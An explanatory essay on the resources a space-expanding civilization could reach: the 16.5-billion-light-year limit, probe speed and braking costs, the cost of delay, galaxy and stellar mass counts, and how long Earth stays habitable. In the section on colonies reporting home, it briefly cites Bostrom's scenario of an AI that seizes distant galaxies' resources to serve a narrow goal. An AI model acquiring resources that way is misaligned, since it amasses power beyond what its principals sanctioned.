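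People on Earth get little use from most of its mass. The deepest mines reach only about four kilometers down. The air, the oceans and the top kilometer of land weigh about 1.8 × 10²¹ kilograms, which is 0.03% of the planet and about a billionth of the solar system's matter. Earth receives a similar share of the Sun's light. Dyson, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Building the Bowl of Heaven* (2014), complained that planets have "too little area and too much mass" to make good homes. Earth has about 12 million tons of mass for each square meter of its surface. Dyson proposed spreading Jupiter into a habitable shell two to three meters thick around the Sun, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*.

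Earth's rock is still useful to the people on its surface because its gravity holds down the air and the sea. A custodian also couldn't easily remove even a little of it. If half the energy were lost as heat, lifting away 1% of Earth's mass over a thousand years would release nearly 700 times as much heat as the planet receives in sunlight over that time. To keep the extra heat below 1% of sunlight, the custodian would have to spread the work over almost 70 million years.

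## How far an expanding civilization could travel

The Sun and its planets are a minute part of the resources an expanding civilization could reach. If its ships could travel at almost the speed of light, it could eventually reach any galaxy that is now within about 16.5 billion light years. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach galaxies farther away than that. How much of that region the civilization could reach depends heavily on the speed of its ships, but leaving a million years later would barely reduce it.

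### Deriving the limit

In a short time dt, light covers a comoving distance of c dt ÷ a(t), where c is the speed of light and *a* is the scale factor. Adding up these steps from today to the infinite future gives the farthest comoving distance light can cover:

D = ∫ c dt ÷ a(t).

In ΛCDM, the expansion rate H (the growth of *a* per unit of time, as a fraction of *a*) is

H = H₀ √(Ω_M ÷ a³ + Ω_Λ).

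H₀ is today's rate, and Ω_M and Ω_Λ are the shares of matter and dark energy in the universe's present energy content. As space grows, the matter term shrinks toward zero, so H settles at a constant value and *a* ends up growing exponentially. Ord uses 0.308 for matter, 0.692 for dark energy and 14.4 billion years for 1/H₀. (Radiation adds another term, but it is too small to matter from now on.)

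Since dt = da ÷ (aH), one can replace time with x = 1/a, which is 1 today and falls to 0 in the infinite future:

D = (c ÷ H₀) × ∫₀¹ dx ÷ √(Ω_Λ + Ω_M x³).

The integral now covers a finite range, and the square root is always between 0.83 and 1, so the integral must be between 1 and 1.20. This puts D between 14.4 and 17.3 billion light years. The integral is 1.146, which gives Ord's figure of 16.5 billion light years.

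Running the same calculation back to the Big Bang gives the radius of the observable universe, 46.4 billion light years. Light covered more comoving distance in the past 13.8 billion years than it will in all the time to come, because each light year it crossed when space was small has since expanded to many light years. As a result, many galaxies in the Hubble Space Telescope's deepest images are already out of reach. Astronomers can identify them by measuring how much the expansion has stretched their light. Ord calculates that a galaxy is out of reach if its light arrives with more than 2.8 times its original wavelength.

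Other calculations agree closely. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022) gives 16.6 billion light years, and the older measurements that Armstrong and Sandberg used imply about 15.4 billion. The corresponding volumes differ by about a quarter. All these figures assume dark energy stays constant.

### Galaxies that recede faster than light

A signal sent now can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, even though those more than 14.4 billion light years away are receding faster than light. The space between the Milky Way and such a galaxy grows by more than one light year per year, but nothing is moving through space faster than light. Ord notes that many writers, including some astrophysicists, wrongly treat 14.4 billion light years as the limit of what anyone can reach.

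A flash of light sent today toward a galaxy 15 billion light years away would eventually reach it, even though the space ahead of the light initially grows by 1.04 light years per year. The gap widens slightly at first, because light covers only one light year per year. But the expansion rate H is still falling toward its final value. As it falls, the distance over which space grows by exactly one light year per year increases, from 14.4 billion light years now to 17.3 billion in the far future. After about one and a half billion years, this distance exceeds the gap between the light and the galaxy, which is still only just over 15 billion light years. From then on, the gap shrinks.

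### Speed

A ship that travels at a constant fraction f of light speed gets f times as far as light. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the ship can reach f³ of the affectable universe. It can reach an eighth at half the speed of light and a thousandth at a tenth.

This rule fails for very slow ships. Below about 2% of light speed, a ship can't get far enough for the unevenness of the universe to average out, so the result depends on which galaxies are nearby. Below about 0.2%, Ord says, a ship starting from Earth might never escape the Milky Way.

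Holding a constant speed also takes energy, because the expansion of space slows a coasting ship relative to its surroundings. The ship keeps passing galaxies that are themselves receding from its starting point. Heyl (2005), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, shows that the ship's momentum falls in exact proportion to 1/*a*, where *a* is the scale factor of the universe, set to 1 at launch. A probe launched at 80% of light speed slows to 55% when *a* reaches 2, and to 13% when *a* reaches 10. One launched at 99% loses speed more slowly at first, and is moving at 96% and 57% at the same points.

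Armstrong and Sandberg counted the galaxies that coasting probes could reach. The table compares their results with the f³ rule. The shares are fractions of the volume that light could reach under the paper's older measurements.

| Launch speed | Farthest distance, coasting (billion light years) | Share of volume, coasting | Share of volume, constant speed | Galaxies reached, coasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
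| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 1.8% | 12.5% | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 | 12% | 51% | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 | 65% | 97% | 4.13 billion |

The galaxy counts include only bright galaxies. All three counts are about 10% higher than the paper's own distances and galaxy density imply, so the ratios between them are unaffected.

A civilization could avoid most of the loss from coasting by stopping along the way to launch again. Sandberg (2018) reports in *Space races* that at 50% of light speed, one stop every billion years extends the range from 4.0 to 7.5 billion light years. A ship that lost no speed while coasting would reach 7.7 billion. Olson similarly assumes that each newly settled galaxy sends ships on to its neighbors, so the frontier moves at a steady speed. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, also uses a steady frontier to study how far self-copying probes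 could have spread by now, and takes a tenth of light speed as the slow case.

Speed affects the size of the endowment more than any remaining uncertainty about the expansion of space does. Coasting probes launched at half the speed of light would reach 1.7 orders of magnitude less than light could. At a tenth of the speed of light, probes would reach three orders of magnitude less if they stopped regularly and nearly four if they did not.

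### Armstrong and Sandberg's case for cheap launches

Present spacecraft travel far slower than light. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why astronomers have found no sign of aliens, estimates that a craft as fast as New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto, would take about 100,000 years to reach the nearest star. Engineers have proposed much faster craft. Project Daedalus, a 1978 design for a fusion rocket, might reach 12% of light speed, and Breakthrough Starshot's tiny laser-driven sails might reach 20%.

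Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilization able to collect most of the Sun's light could use a few hours' worth of it to launch probes to every galaxy within range. They assume engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does. Nature already makes small objects that build large ones, such as acorns, which can weigh as little as a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns.

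Each probe carries a small machine that can copy itself. The machine lands on an asteroid, builds industry from local material, and then sends copies to the other stars in its galaxy. The paper uses a mass of 30 grams for this machine, including its computer. Memory would take up little of that, since DNA can store about 10²¹ bits per gram. The paper's upper limit is 500 tons, the mass of the copying machinery in a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas.

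Slowing down at the far end is harder than speeding up. A fixed launcher, such as a long line of electromagnets, can do the accelerating, but the probe has to bring its own brakes. For a rocket, the mass needed is

starting mass ÷ final mass = exp(artanh(v/c) ÷ s),

where v is the speed it must lose and s measures how much push the fuel gives, as a fraction of light speed. The paper puts s at 0.040 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for a rocket that burns matter with antimatter. To stop from half the speed of light with fission, the exponent is 0.549 ÷ 0.040, or nearly 14. The probe must then start out about a million times as heavy as what arrives, so 30 grams needs a probe of about 31 tons. Stopping the same 30 grams from 99% of light speed with fission would take a rocket heavier than Jupiter. Each fuel therefore has a practical top speed.

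The last column below gives the energy for the whole program as the time the Sun takes to emit it. These times assume that a Dyson swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and that the launchers waste half of the energy they receive.

| Fuel for braking | Launch speed | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tons | 2 | 30 minutes |
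| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The program needs so little energy because the probes do nearly all the work after they arrive. Once a probe is moving, it needs no more energy to reach a distant galaxy than a near one, so the launchers can aim at every galaxy directly instead of sending probes from star to star, as expansion is usually pictured.

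Some of these assumptions are generous. The antimatter entry, for example, depends on factories turning half of the energy they receive into antimatter. Other assumptions are cautious. The probes don't use magnetic sails, which would slow them by pushing against the thin gas around the target galaxy and so greatly reduce the fuel they need. They also don't rely on the expansion of space to slow them, though it would do much of the braking on the longest trips. The launchers could also save energy by aiming at clusters and letting each probe that arrives spread to nearby galaxies.

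### Whether the probes would survive

Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of their design. Small errors in either have large effects because both enter through exponentials. They assume that a fission rocket can extract 90% of the theoretical energy in its uranium. At 50%, which they say current reactor designs could exceed, the probe's mass rises from 31 tons to about 3,500 tons. The launches would then use about two days of the Sun's output instead of half an hour's, which is still very little.

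Dust could do more damage. The paper assumes that a probe can survive a blast about as strong as a hand grenade's. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits that hard. On the longest trips, a probe would meet between three and four such grains on average. About one probe in 30 would meet none, so the plan is to send 40 to each galaxy. With ten times as much dust, a probe would be hit 34 times on average, and getting one through would take about 700 trillion launches. Travel beyond the Local Group would then become problematic, according to the paper.

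That estimate is too pessimistic about dust, because it assumes dust will always be as dense as it is now, but dust thins out as space expands. A rough correction, not in the paper, cuts the expected number of hits by nearly two-thirds. With that correction, about 200,000 probes per galaxy would be enough even with ten times the dust, and launching them all would take at most a year or two of the Sun's energy output.

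In another respect, the estimate is too optimistic, because it assumes each probe exposes only one square centimeter to the dust ahead. A 35-ton probe that narrow would be 18 kilometers long even if it were solid uranium. A wider probe would hit more grains, though it could also carry a thicker shield.

Gas is also a hazard. Sandberg calculates that at 87% of light speed, the gas inside a galaxy would strike the front of a probe with 46,000 watts per square meter, over 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. The gas between galaxies is far thinner, so the danger is greatest at the beginning and end of the trip. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that probes might need to launch from staging points outside the Milky Way.

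The probe must also still work when it arrives. No machine has ever run for anything close to a billion years. Radiation gradually ruins electronics, and the equipment that repairs the damage can itself break down. Ord suggests some combination of toughness, self-repair and spares, which he says would take very impressive engineering.

Greater speed would shorten the trip for those on board, because moving clocks run slow, but it would also make collisions with dust worse. At 99% of light speed, one year passes on the probe for every seven outside. Heyl considers a rocket that accelerates at one Earth gravity and then brakes at the same rate. Its crew could cover 99% of the maximum distance in about a century of their own time. But at the midpoint the ship would be moving so fast that its energy would be about 14 billion times its energy at rest.

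A probe would also need telescopes and some way to steer, because its launchers would have to predict the target galaxy's position from old information. Astronomers see a galaxy 10 billion light years away as it was about 7 billion years ago, and light leaving now would take another 16 billion years to reach it. The launchers' information would therefore be 23 billion years out of date.

Thirty grams looks very optimistic for a machine that can do all this. The upper figure of 500 tons leaves much more room, and launching that much to every galaxy would take the Sun's output for about 900 to 11,000 years. Spending 11,000 years on the launches would put about two millionths of the affectable universe out of reach. Energy is therefore unlikely to stop an expanding civilization. It is much less certain whether, and at what speed, a machine could survive the trip and rebuild an industry on arrival.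 Until someone knows, the full affectable universe is best treated as an upper limit on what a civilization could settle.

### How long the journeys take

By Ord's figures, a civilization expanding at light speed would reach half of the galaxies in the affectable universe within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. Ships that hold any constant fraction of light speed can reach only a smaller region, but they would reach the same shares of its galaxies in the same times.

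It takes so long to reach even half the reachable volume because most of a sphere's volume is near its surface. The last part of the journey is also the slowest. Once distances between remote galaxies are doubling every 12 billion years, light covers only half of its remaining comoving distance in each doubling, so a ship headed for the very edge would never arrive.

### What delay costs

The radius of the affectable universe shrinks each year by one light year out of 16.5 billion. Its volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion, by about one part in 5 billion a year, or roughly three galaxies. Waiting 50 million years to expand would put about 1% of the volume out of reach, waiting a billion years roughly 20%, and waiting 10 billion years about 80%.

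Small gains in speed can make up for very long waits. Going from 80% to 81% of light speed would add nearly 4% to the volume a civilization could reach, as much as it would lose by waiting about 200 million years. In *To reduce astronomical waste*, a blog post about the paper, Armstrong advises a civilization to take its time with research and then go very fast.

Several commenters on the post thought this advice would fail in practice. One objection was that a group that waits might find that others have already taken everything nearby and can block its way. Another was that settling a few galaxies early would give a civilization far more resources for research, so it could expand and improve its ships at the same time. Sandberg's analysis of such races partly supports the advice, because a faster probe that leaves later can still arrive first. Over a billion light years, a speed gain of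 one part in a billion makes up for about a year's wait.

Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, light leaving the Milky Way will no longer reach anything beyond the Local Group, and also cites published estimates of 100 and 175 billion years for this limit. On Ord's figures, the affectable universe will by then have shrunk to a comoving radius of about 6 million light years, almost exactly the distance Olson gives for NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the group. Slower ships would have to leave sooner, within about 80 billion years for those travelling at 2% of light speed. The group's 55 galaxies are a few billionths of the roughly 20 billion within reach today.

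A civilization could reduce this isolation by moving stars to the Local Group before cosmic expansion puts them out of reach. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, imagines enclosing stars in Dyson swarms and using their light to power engines that push them there. If the ships and the stars could move at up to a tenth of light speed, this would work for suitable stars within about 200 million light years. Thirty billion years from now, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise. But Hooper assumes that all the energy goes into moving the star, and doesn't specify an engine design.

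### How far away colonies can still report home

Most galaxies that a fast civilization could settle are too far away ever to send word back. Olson treats the 16.6 billion light years that light can still cover as a budget. A ship traveling a distance R at a fraction v of light speed uses up R/v of the budget, because that's how far light would have gone in the same time. A message home uses another R. Setting the total equal to 16.6 billion light years gives

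R = 16.6 × v ÷ (1 + v).

If ships travel at close to light speed, settlements up to about 8.3 billion light years away can report back to the origin. That is half the maximum distance the ships can reach, so only an eighth of the settled volume is close enough. Slower ships settle a smaller region, but a larger share of it can report back, rising to half at 26% of light speed.

Whether galaxies that could never send anything back count as part of the endowment depends on what the civilization wants them for. Olson quotes a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI cares only about its home planet but gathers distant resources to compute better plans and build stronger defenses. Such galaxies would be worthless to that AI, so its useful endowment would be at most an eighth of the full one. A civilization that valued distant settlements for their own sake would count those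 galaxies too.

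## What the reachable region contains

The affectable universe contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, whose stars together have about 1.6 × 10²⁰ times the mass of the Sun and give off about 10²⁰ times its light. The number of galaxies is much less certain than the totals for mass and light. It could be wrong by a factor of several, because it depends on how small a clump of stars counts as a galaxy.

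### Counting galaxies

The affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and a volume of 1.88 × 10¹³ cubic million light years. In *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024) used newer measurements of the expansion and got a radius of 16.68 billion light years, which makes the volume about 3% larger.

To turn volume into galaxies, Ord took a density from Conselice, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8*. That paper combined many surveys to see how the number of galaxies has changed over time, and fitted the results with

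log φ = −1.08 × log t − 0.26,

where t is the age of the universe in billions of years and φ is the number of galaxies per cubic megaparsec. (A megaparsec is 3.26 million light years.) At today's age of 13.8 billion years, φ is 0.032, or about 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years. Multiplying the unrounded density by the volume gives 17.5 billion galaxies, which Ord rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty.

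Most of the uncertainty in the number of galaxies comes from small ones. The surveys of nearby space that Conselice and colleagues used mostly stop at galaxies with 10⁸ or 10⁹ solar masses of stars. They extended the fitted curves down to 10⁶ solar masses, stopping there because most smaller objects are star clusters or debris from collisions between galaxies. They also compared their results with an earlier count of nearby galaxies, which implies a density of about 0.09 per cubic megaparsec. At that density, the affectable universe would have nearly 50 billion galaxies.

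A newer survey, *PAC in DESI. I. Galaxy Stellar Mass Function into the 10^6M⊙ Frontier* (2025), counts many of these small galaxies directly, down to about a million solar masses. According to *Luminosity and stellar mass functions of faint photometric satellites* (2025), it found that red galaxies become much more common below about 300 million solar masses. The slope it measured implies about 30 times as many red galaxies for each tenfold decrease in mass, compared with three or four times as many blue ones.

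Armstrong and Sandberg gave a much lower total of 4.13 billion galaxies for probes launched at 99% of light speed. Their total is lower partly because they counted only "bright" galaxies, at a density of about 0.013 per cubic megaparsec, and Ord's density is 2.5 times as high. Their probes also coast after launch, so they reach a smaller volume than Ord's, which is 1.9 times as large.

### Two trillion galaxies

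The popular figure of two trillion galaxies in the observable universe also comes from Conselice and colleagues, who calculated the total in two ways, got 2.8 trillion and 1.2 trillion, and took the average. Both totals count galaxies as they would appear through a telescope, which shows distant galaxies as they were long ago. About two-thirds of the two trillion would appear as they were when the universe was less than about 1.2 billion years old. Galaxies were smaller and more numerous then, and many have since merged. Ord applies today's density of galaxies to the whole observable universe and gets 400 billion.

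Measurements of the night sky seemed to cast doubt on the estimate of two trillion galaxies. Galaxies too faint to see individually still add to the background glow of the sky. Near Earth, sunlight scattered by dust in the solar system outshines this glow, but the New Horizons probe is so far from the Sun that the dust hardly matters. In 2021, its science team reported seeing only about half as much light as two trillion galaxies should produce. *New Horizons spacecraft answers the question* (2021) put the number of galaxies in the hundreds of billions.

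The probe's camera had also found twice as much light as catalogued galaxies could explain, according to *New Horizons Spacecraft Answers Question*, a release from STScI, where Postman works. In *New Horizons Observations of the Cosmic Optical Background* (2020), the team calculated that galaxies could account for the excess only if surveys were missing half of those above a certain brightness, or if much fainter ones were unexpectedly common.

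The excess has since mostly disappeared. *New Synoptic Observations of the Cosmic Optical Background with New Horizons* (Postman, Lauer and colleagues, 2024) reports images of 16 dark patches of sky and finds that the team had previously subtracted too little of the Milky Way light that dust scatters toward the camera. The corrected background is 11.2 nanowatts per square meter per steradian (a unit of sky area), and known galaxies account for 8.2 of that. The remaining 3.0 has an uncertainty of 2.0, so there may be no excess at all.

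Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Background light absorbs very energetic gamma rays on their way to Earth, and the amount of absorption fits the light of known galaxies, though some analyses allow for more light. Tompkins, Driver and Robotham (2025), in *SKYSURF IX*, added up the light of galaxies in Hubble images and found that any other source could contribute very little. A 2023 analysis of New Horizons images by another group found a background twice as bright. Postman and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they noted that in seven of their 16 fields, the total sky brightness before any subtraction was lower than the background that group reported.

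None of this rules out two trillion galaxies, because including very faint galaxies raises the count much more than the total light. Postman and colleagues estimate that including galaxies up to 40 times fainter than their usual limit would add about 8% to the light of known galaxies. By Conselice and colleagues' formula, the same step would multiply the number of galaxies by about seven. The sky measurements are therefore better evidence about the endowment's light than about its number of galaxies. If stars produced all of the unexplained glow, the total light from galaxies and the space between them would be 37%, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, more than the catalogues show.

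### Weighing the stars

A civilization could do much more with a large galaxy than with a small one, so mass is a more useful measure of the reachable resources than the number of galaxies. Ord notes that if astronomers find many more small galaxies, the count will rise but the average galaxy will be less massive.

*Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2022), a survey that measured distances to about 330,000 galaxies, found 2.97 × 10⁸ solar masses of stars per cubic megaparsec in the nearby universe and calculated that these stars make up 4.9% of all ordinary matter. The first two rows of the table apply these figures to the affectable universe's volume of 5.4 × 10¹¹ cubic megaparsecs. The third row uses an average density of 2.7 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms of matter per cubic meter, which follows from Ord's figures for the expansion rate and the share of matter.

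| In the affectable universe | Solar masses | Kilograms | Share of all matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁵⁰ | 0.75% |
| All ordinary matter | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 6.5 × 10⁵¹ | 15% |
| All matter, including dark matter | 2.1 × 10²² | 4.2 × 10⁵² | 100% |

These totals conflict with Ord's estimate of 10²¹ to 10²³ stars with an average mass of half the Sun's. At that average, GAMA's total comes to about 3 × 10²⁰ stars, a third of Ord's low end. The high end is impossible, since 10²³ such stars would weigh more than twice as much as all the matter in the region, including dark matter. Even 10²² would need more ordinary matter than the region contains.

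Most galaxies in the count are dwarfs, so the average galaxy has far fewer stars than the Milky Way. Dividing GAMA's stellar mass by 17.5 billion galaxies gives about 9 billion solar masses per galaxy, or about 18 billion stars of Ord's average size. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the Milky Way has 250 billion stars. If 20 billion galaxies each had that many, the total would be 5 × 10²¹ stars, which is in Ord's range.

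GAMA's figure is more uncertain than the survey's quoted 1%. Astronomers measure a galaxy's light and infer its mass by assuming how many faint stars accompany each bright one. If there are more faint stars than assumed, the total mass could be up to twice as high and the average mass per star lower. Together, those changes could bring the number of stars close to 10²¹, but not to 10²².

If elements heavier than helium make up about 1.5% of the mass of other stars, as they do in the Sun, the stars in the affectable universe contain about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ solar masses of these elements.

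### A ladder of power

In the 1960s the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted possible civilizations by whether they controlled the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Ord argues that these are natural stopping points because using more of one's own planet, star or galaxy is generally easier than expanding to the next level. He uses the affectable universe as the fourth level, where others have proposed the whole universe, and adds a starting level for Mesopotamia when writing began.

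| Level | Territory | Power in watts | Increase from the level before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early Mesopotamia | 10⁸ | |
| 1 | Earth's sunlight | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about a billion |
| 2 | The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | about a billion |
| 3 | The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 100 billion |
| 4 | The affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | a billion |

Ord places humanity at level 0.55, based on a power use of 12 terawatts. Using 19 terawatts would raise that only to 0.57, because each level covers many orders of magnitude. A civilization that never left Earth could reach level 1 at most.

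The reachable region contains about 20 billion galaxies, but together they emit only a billion times as much light as the Milky Way. The average galaxy in the count is therefore about a twentieth as luminous as the Milky Way.

The background light of the sky provides a rough check on that top rung. Tompkins and colleagues put the total visible and near-infrared background at 25 nanowatts per square meter per steradian, so every cubic meter of space contains about 10⁻¹⁵ joules of old starlight. The expansion of space has weakened this light. If stars had shone at a steady rate since the Big Bang, about 55% of the energy they emitted would remain. Correcting for this loss and dividing by 13.8 billion years gives an average output of 4.4 × 10⁻³³ watts per cubic meter, or 7 × 10⁴⁶ watts for the affectable universe.

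This is an average over the past, and fewer stars form now than at the peak several billion years after the Big Bang, so today's output in visible light should be lower. But the calculation leaves out starlight that dust absorbed and re-emitted as far-infrared radiation, which would raise the total. Ord's 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts is probably right to within a factor of three.

Ord's figure for starlight is also consistent with the mass of the stars. It equals the light of about 10²⁰ Suns, from 1.6 × 10²⁰ solar masses of stars. Most stars are much dimmer than the Sun for their mass, but a few very bright ones make up most of the difference.

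### Matter that may be out of reach

Ord warns that about 98% of the matter in the affectable universe may be unusable, because it is dark matter or extremely thin gas between the galaxies. The remaining 2% is about 4 × 10²⁰ solar masses. Stars make up just over a third of that, and most of the rest is gas in and around galaxies and the remains of dead stars.

Dark matter makes up about 85% of all matter. Astronomers have detected it only through its gravity, which holds galaxies and clusters together. A civilization could make some use of that gravity, but without new physics it couldn't build anything from dark matter or burn it as fuel.

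The gas between galaxies is ordinary matter, mostly hydrogen, which a civilization could use, but it is spread so thinly that it would be hard to collect. If the gas were perfectly even, a cube 27 light years on a side would contain one Earth mass. The expansion of space also keeps thinning it out. The real gas is clumpy, so a civilization could start with the denser parts, but even those are far less dense than stars.

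The mass available to a civilization varies by up to two orders of magnitude, depending on which kinds of matter it can use. A civilization limited to stars would have 1.6 × 10²⁰ solar masses. One that could also gather all the gas would have 20 times the mass in stars, and one that could use dark matter too would have about 130 times the mass in stars. The total starlight is the same in all three cases, because neither dark matter nor intergalactic gas shines like a star.

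Ord's total for everything in the region is about 10⁵³ kilograms, or 10⁷⁰ joules, but 69% of that is dark energy. Nobody knows how to extract energy from it. If someone found a way, dark energy would eventually exceed every other source, because in the standard model the amount of it grows as space expands.

### Earlier estimates

Published estimates of the number of stars in the endowment range from 10¹³ to 10²³, mainly because their authors counted different regions.

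| Estimate | Region | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Virgo Supercluster | 10¹³ |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Reachable by probes at 50% of light speed | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Reachable by probes at 99% of light speed | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Arbital | Reachable by probes from Earth | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Ord, 2021 | Reachable by light | 10²¹ to 10²³ |
| Calculated from *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* | Reachable by light | 3 × 10²⁰ |

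Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" counted only the 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which was enough to show that delay would lose a great deal. The supercluster is about 110 million light years across, so the affectable universe has some 27 million times its volume. Multiplying 10¹³ stars by 27 million gives 2.7 × 10²⁰, close to the figure from GAMA. The early estimate therefore implies about the right density of stars, but it covered only a tiny part of what a civilization could reach.

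Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the two larger figures. They match the galaxy counts in Armstrong and Sandberg's study if each bright galaxy has about 50 billion stars. The figure for 99% of light speed also implies a density of stars within about 20% of the one GAMA implies. That figure is lower than 3 × 10²⁰ mainly because the probes coast. Assuming 100 billion stars in each of the same four billion galaxies gives Arbital's figure.

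## How long Earth stays habitable

If nobody intervenes, Earth will probably stay fit for people for about a billion years at most, and for land plants for 1 to 1.9 billion. The Sun is slowly brightening, and plants will eventually run out of carbon dioxide or overheat. Anyone able to shade the planet could delay this for billions of years using few resources.

### How a brighter Sun ends life on Earth

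The Sun brightens because its core contracts as fusion turns hydrogen into helium, which makes fusion run faster. Schröder and Smith (2008), in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, put the increase at 1% every 110 million years, or 10% over the next billion. On a planet without feedbacks, 10% more sunlight would add only about 6 kelvins. On Earth, warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps heat, so the warming would be about twice as large if carbon dioxide stayed at its present level.

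For most of Earth's history, a natural thermostat has offset the Sun's brightening. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which dissolves in rain and reacts with silicate rock, a process called weathering. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where organisms build them into carbonate shells that settle on the seafloor. The seafloor eventually sinks into the mantle, where heat releases the carbon dioxide again. Rock weathers faster in a warmer, wetter climate, so a brighter Sun leaves less carbon dioxide in the air and weakens the greenhouse effect. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) puts the cycle's response time at about half a million years, fast enough to keep up with the Sun.

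How far carbon dioxide has to fall depends on the rock. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, use the standard formula

W ÷ W₀ = exp((T − T₀) ÷ Tₑ) × (p ÷ p₀)^β,

where W is the rate of weathering, T is the average temperature, p is the pressure of carbon dioxide in the soil, and the zeros mark reference values. Tₑ is the warming that would speed up weathering 2.7 times, and β measures how strongly weathering responds to carbon dioxide. Over long periods, weathering removes carbon dioxide as fast as volcanoes supply it. If the supply is steady, W stays at W₀, and any rise in T forces p down. With the values that most early studies used (13.7 kelvins for Tₑ and 0.25 for β), 3 kelvins of warming goes with a 58% fall in soil carbon dioxide. With newer values based on past climates (31 kelvins and 0.41), the fall is only 21%.

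Haqq-Misra and Wolf simulated the two extremes of how strongly weathering responds to temperature. In one, it doesn't respond at all and carbon dioxide stays at 400 parts per million (ppm). In the other, it responds so strongly that the temperature never changes.

| Billions of years from now | Increase in sunlight | Average temperature if carbon dioxide stays the same | Carbon dioxide if temperature stays the same |
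|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 °C | 400 ppm |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 23 °C | 135 ppm |
| 1.0 | 9.1% | 28 °C | 34 ppm |
| 1.5 | 14.3% | 36 °C | 6 ppm |
| 2.0 | 20% | 75 °C | 0.45 ppm |

Plants overheat in the first case and run out of carbon dioxide in the second. Most plants, including wheat, rice and nearly all trees, use C3 photosynthesis, which stops working when carbon dioxide falls to somewhere between 30 and 150 ppm. C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves and can live on 10 ppm or less.

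Oxygen falls as photosynthesis declines, because decay, volcanic gases and the weathering of rock keep using it up. The oceans disappear last. Cold air high above the ground now freezes out water vapor before it can rise further. When the average surface temperature nears 77 °C, the atmosphere enters a state called a moist greenhouse, in which the vapor gets through, ultraviolet light splits it, and the hydrogen escapes into space. In a runaway greenhouse, evaporation and warming reinforce each other until the oceans have boiled away.

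### From 100 million years to 1.8 billion

In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield made the first estimate of when falling carbon dioxide would end the biosphere. They expected the level to reach 150 ppm within about 100 million years and took that as the limit, leaving out C4 plants, which can survive on less. In 1992, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting used a better climate model, assumed C4 plants could survive down to 10 ppm, and estimated that the biosphere would last another 900 million years. In their model, heat alone would have killed the plants after 1.5 billion years.

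Most estimates from the following three decades fell between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because many of these studies reused Caldeira and Kasting's climate model or a closely related one, as Haqq-Misra and Wolf point out.

Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, estimate that oxygen will stay above 1% of today's level for another 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years, where the range is the standard deviation between model runs. They ran a model of Earth's chemistry and climate about 400,000 times with randomly chosen settings, starting 600 million years ago, and continued into the future the 4,787 runs that reached roughly today's air, temperature and seawater. In these runs, oxygen falls from 10% to 1% of today's level in only about 30 million years. Removing land plants from the model hardly changed when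 oxygen fell.

Graham and colleagues revised the assumptions about rock and plants. With the newer weathering values, the thermostat is weaker and carbon dioxide falls more slowly. The decline of plants slows the fall further. Roots and soil organisms keep carbon dioxide in the soil at about ten times its level in the air, which speeds up weathering. As plants die off, the soil loses this extra carbon dioxide and weathering slows. In the study's main example, carbon dioxide in the air stops falling after about 1.1 billion years and then rises for a time. Land plants die of heat rather than lack of carbon dioxide, after 1.6 to 1.86 billion years.

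The upper figure depends on a generous heat limit. Earlier studies assumed that plants die at 50 °C, but Graham and colleagues note that one Death Valley plant photosynthesizes best at 47 °C and nearly as well at 50 °C. They set the limit at 65 °C because of a grass that grows in geothermal soil. The grass can survive weeks of daily ten-hour exposure to that temperature, but only if its roots host a fungus that carries a particular virus. The result also depends on how strongly rock weathering responds to temperature. One recent study of clays supports a strong response, in which case plants could still run out of carbon dioxide before the heat kills them.

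*Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) tested two things that the 2024 model left out, the weathering of rock on the ocean floor and random variation in volcanic activity. If seafloor weathering depends strongly on temperature, plants last about 300 million years less and die of starvation instead of heat. With small variations in volcanic activity, fewer than 1% of model runs ended before 800 million years, but with the largest variations, 84% did.

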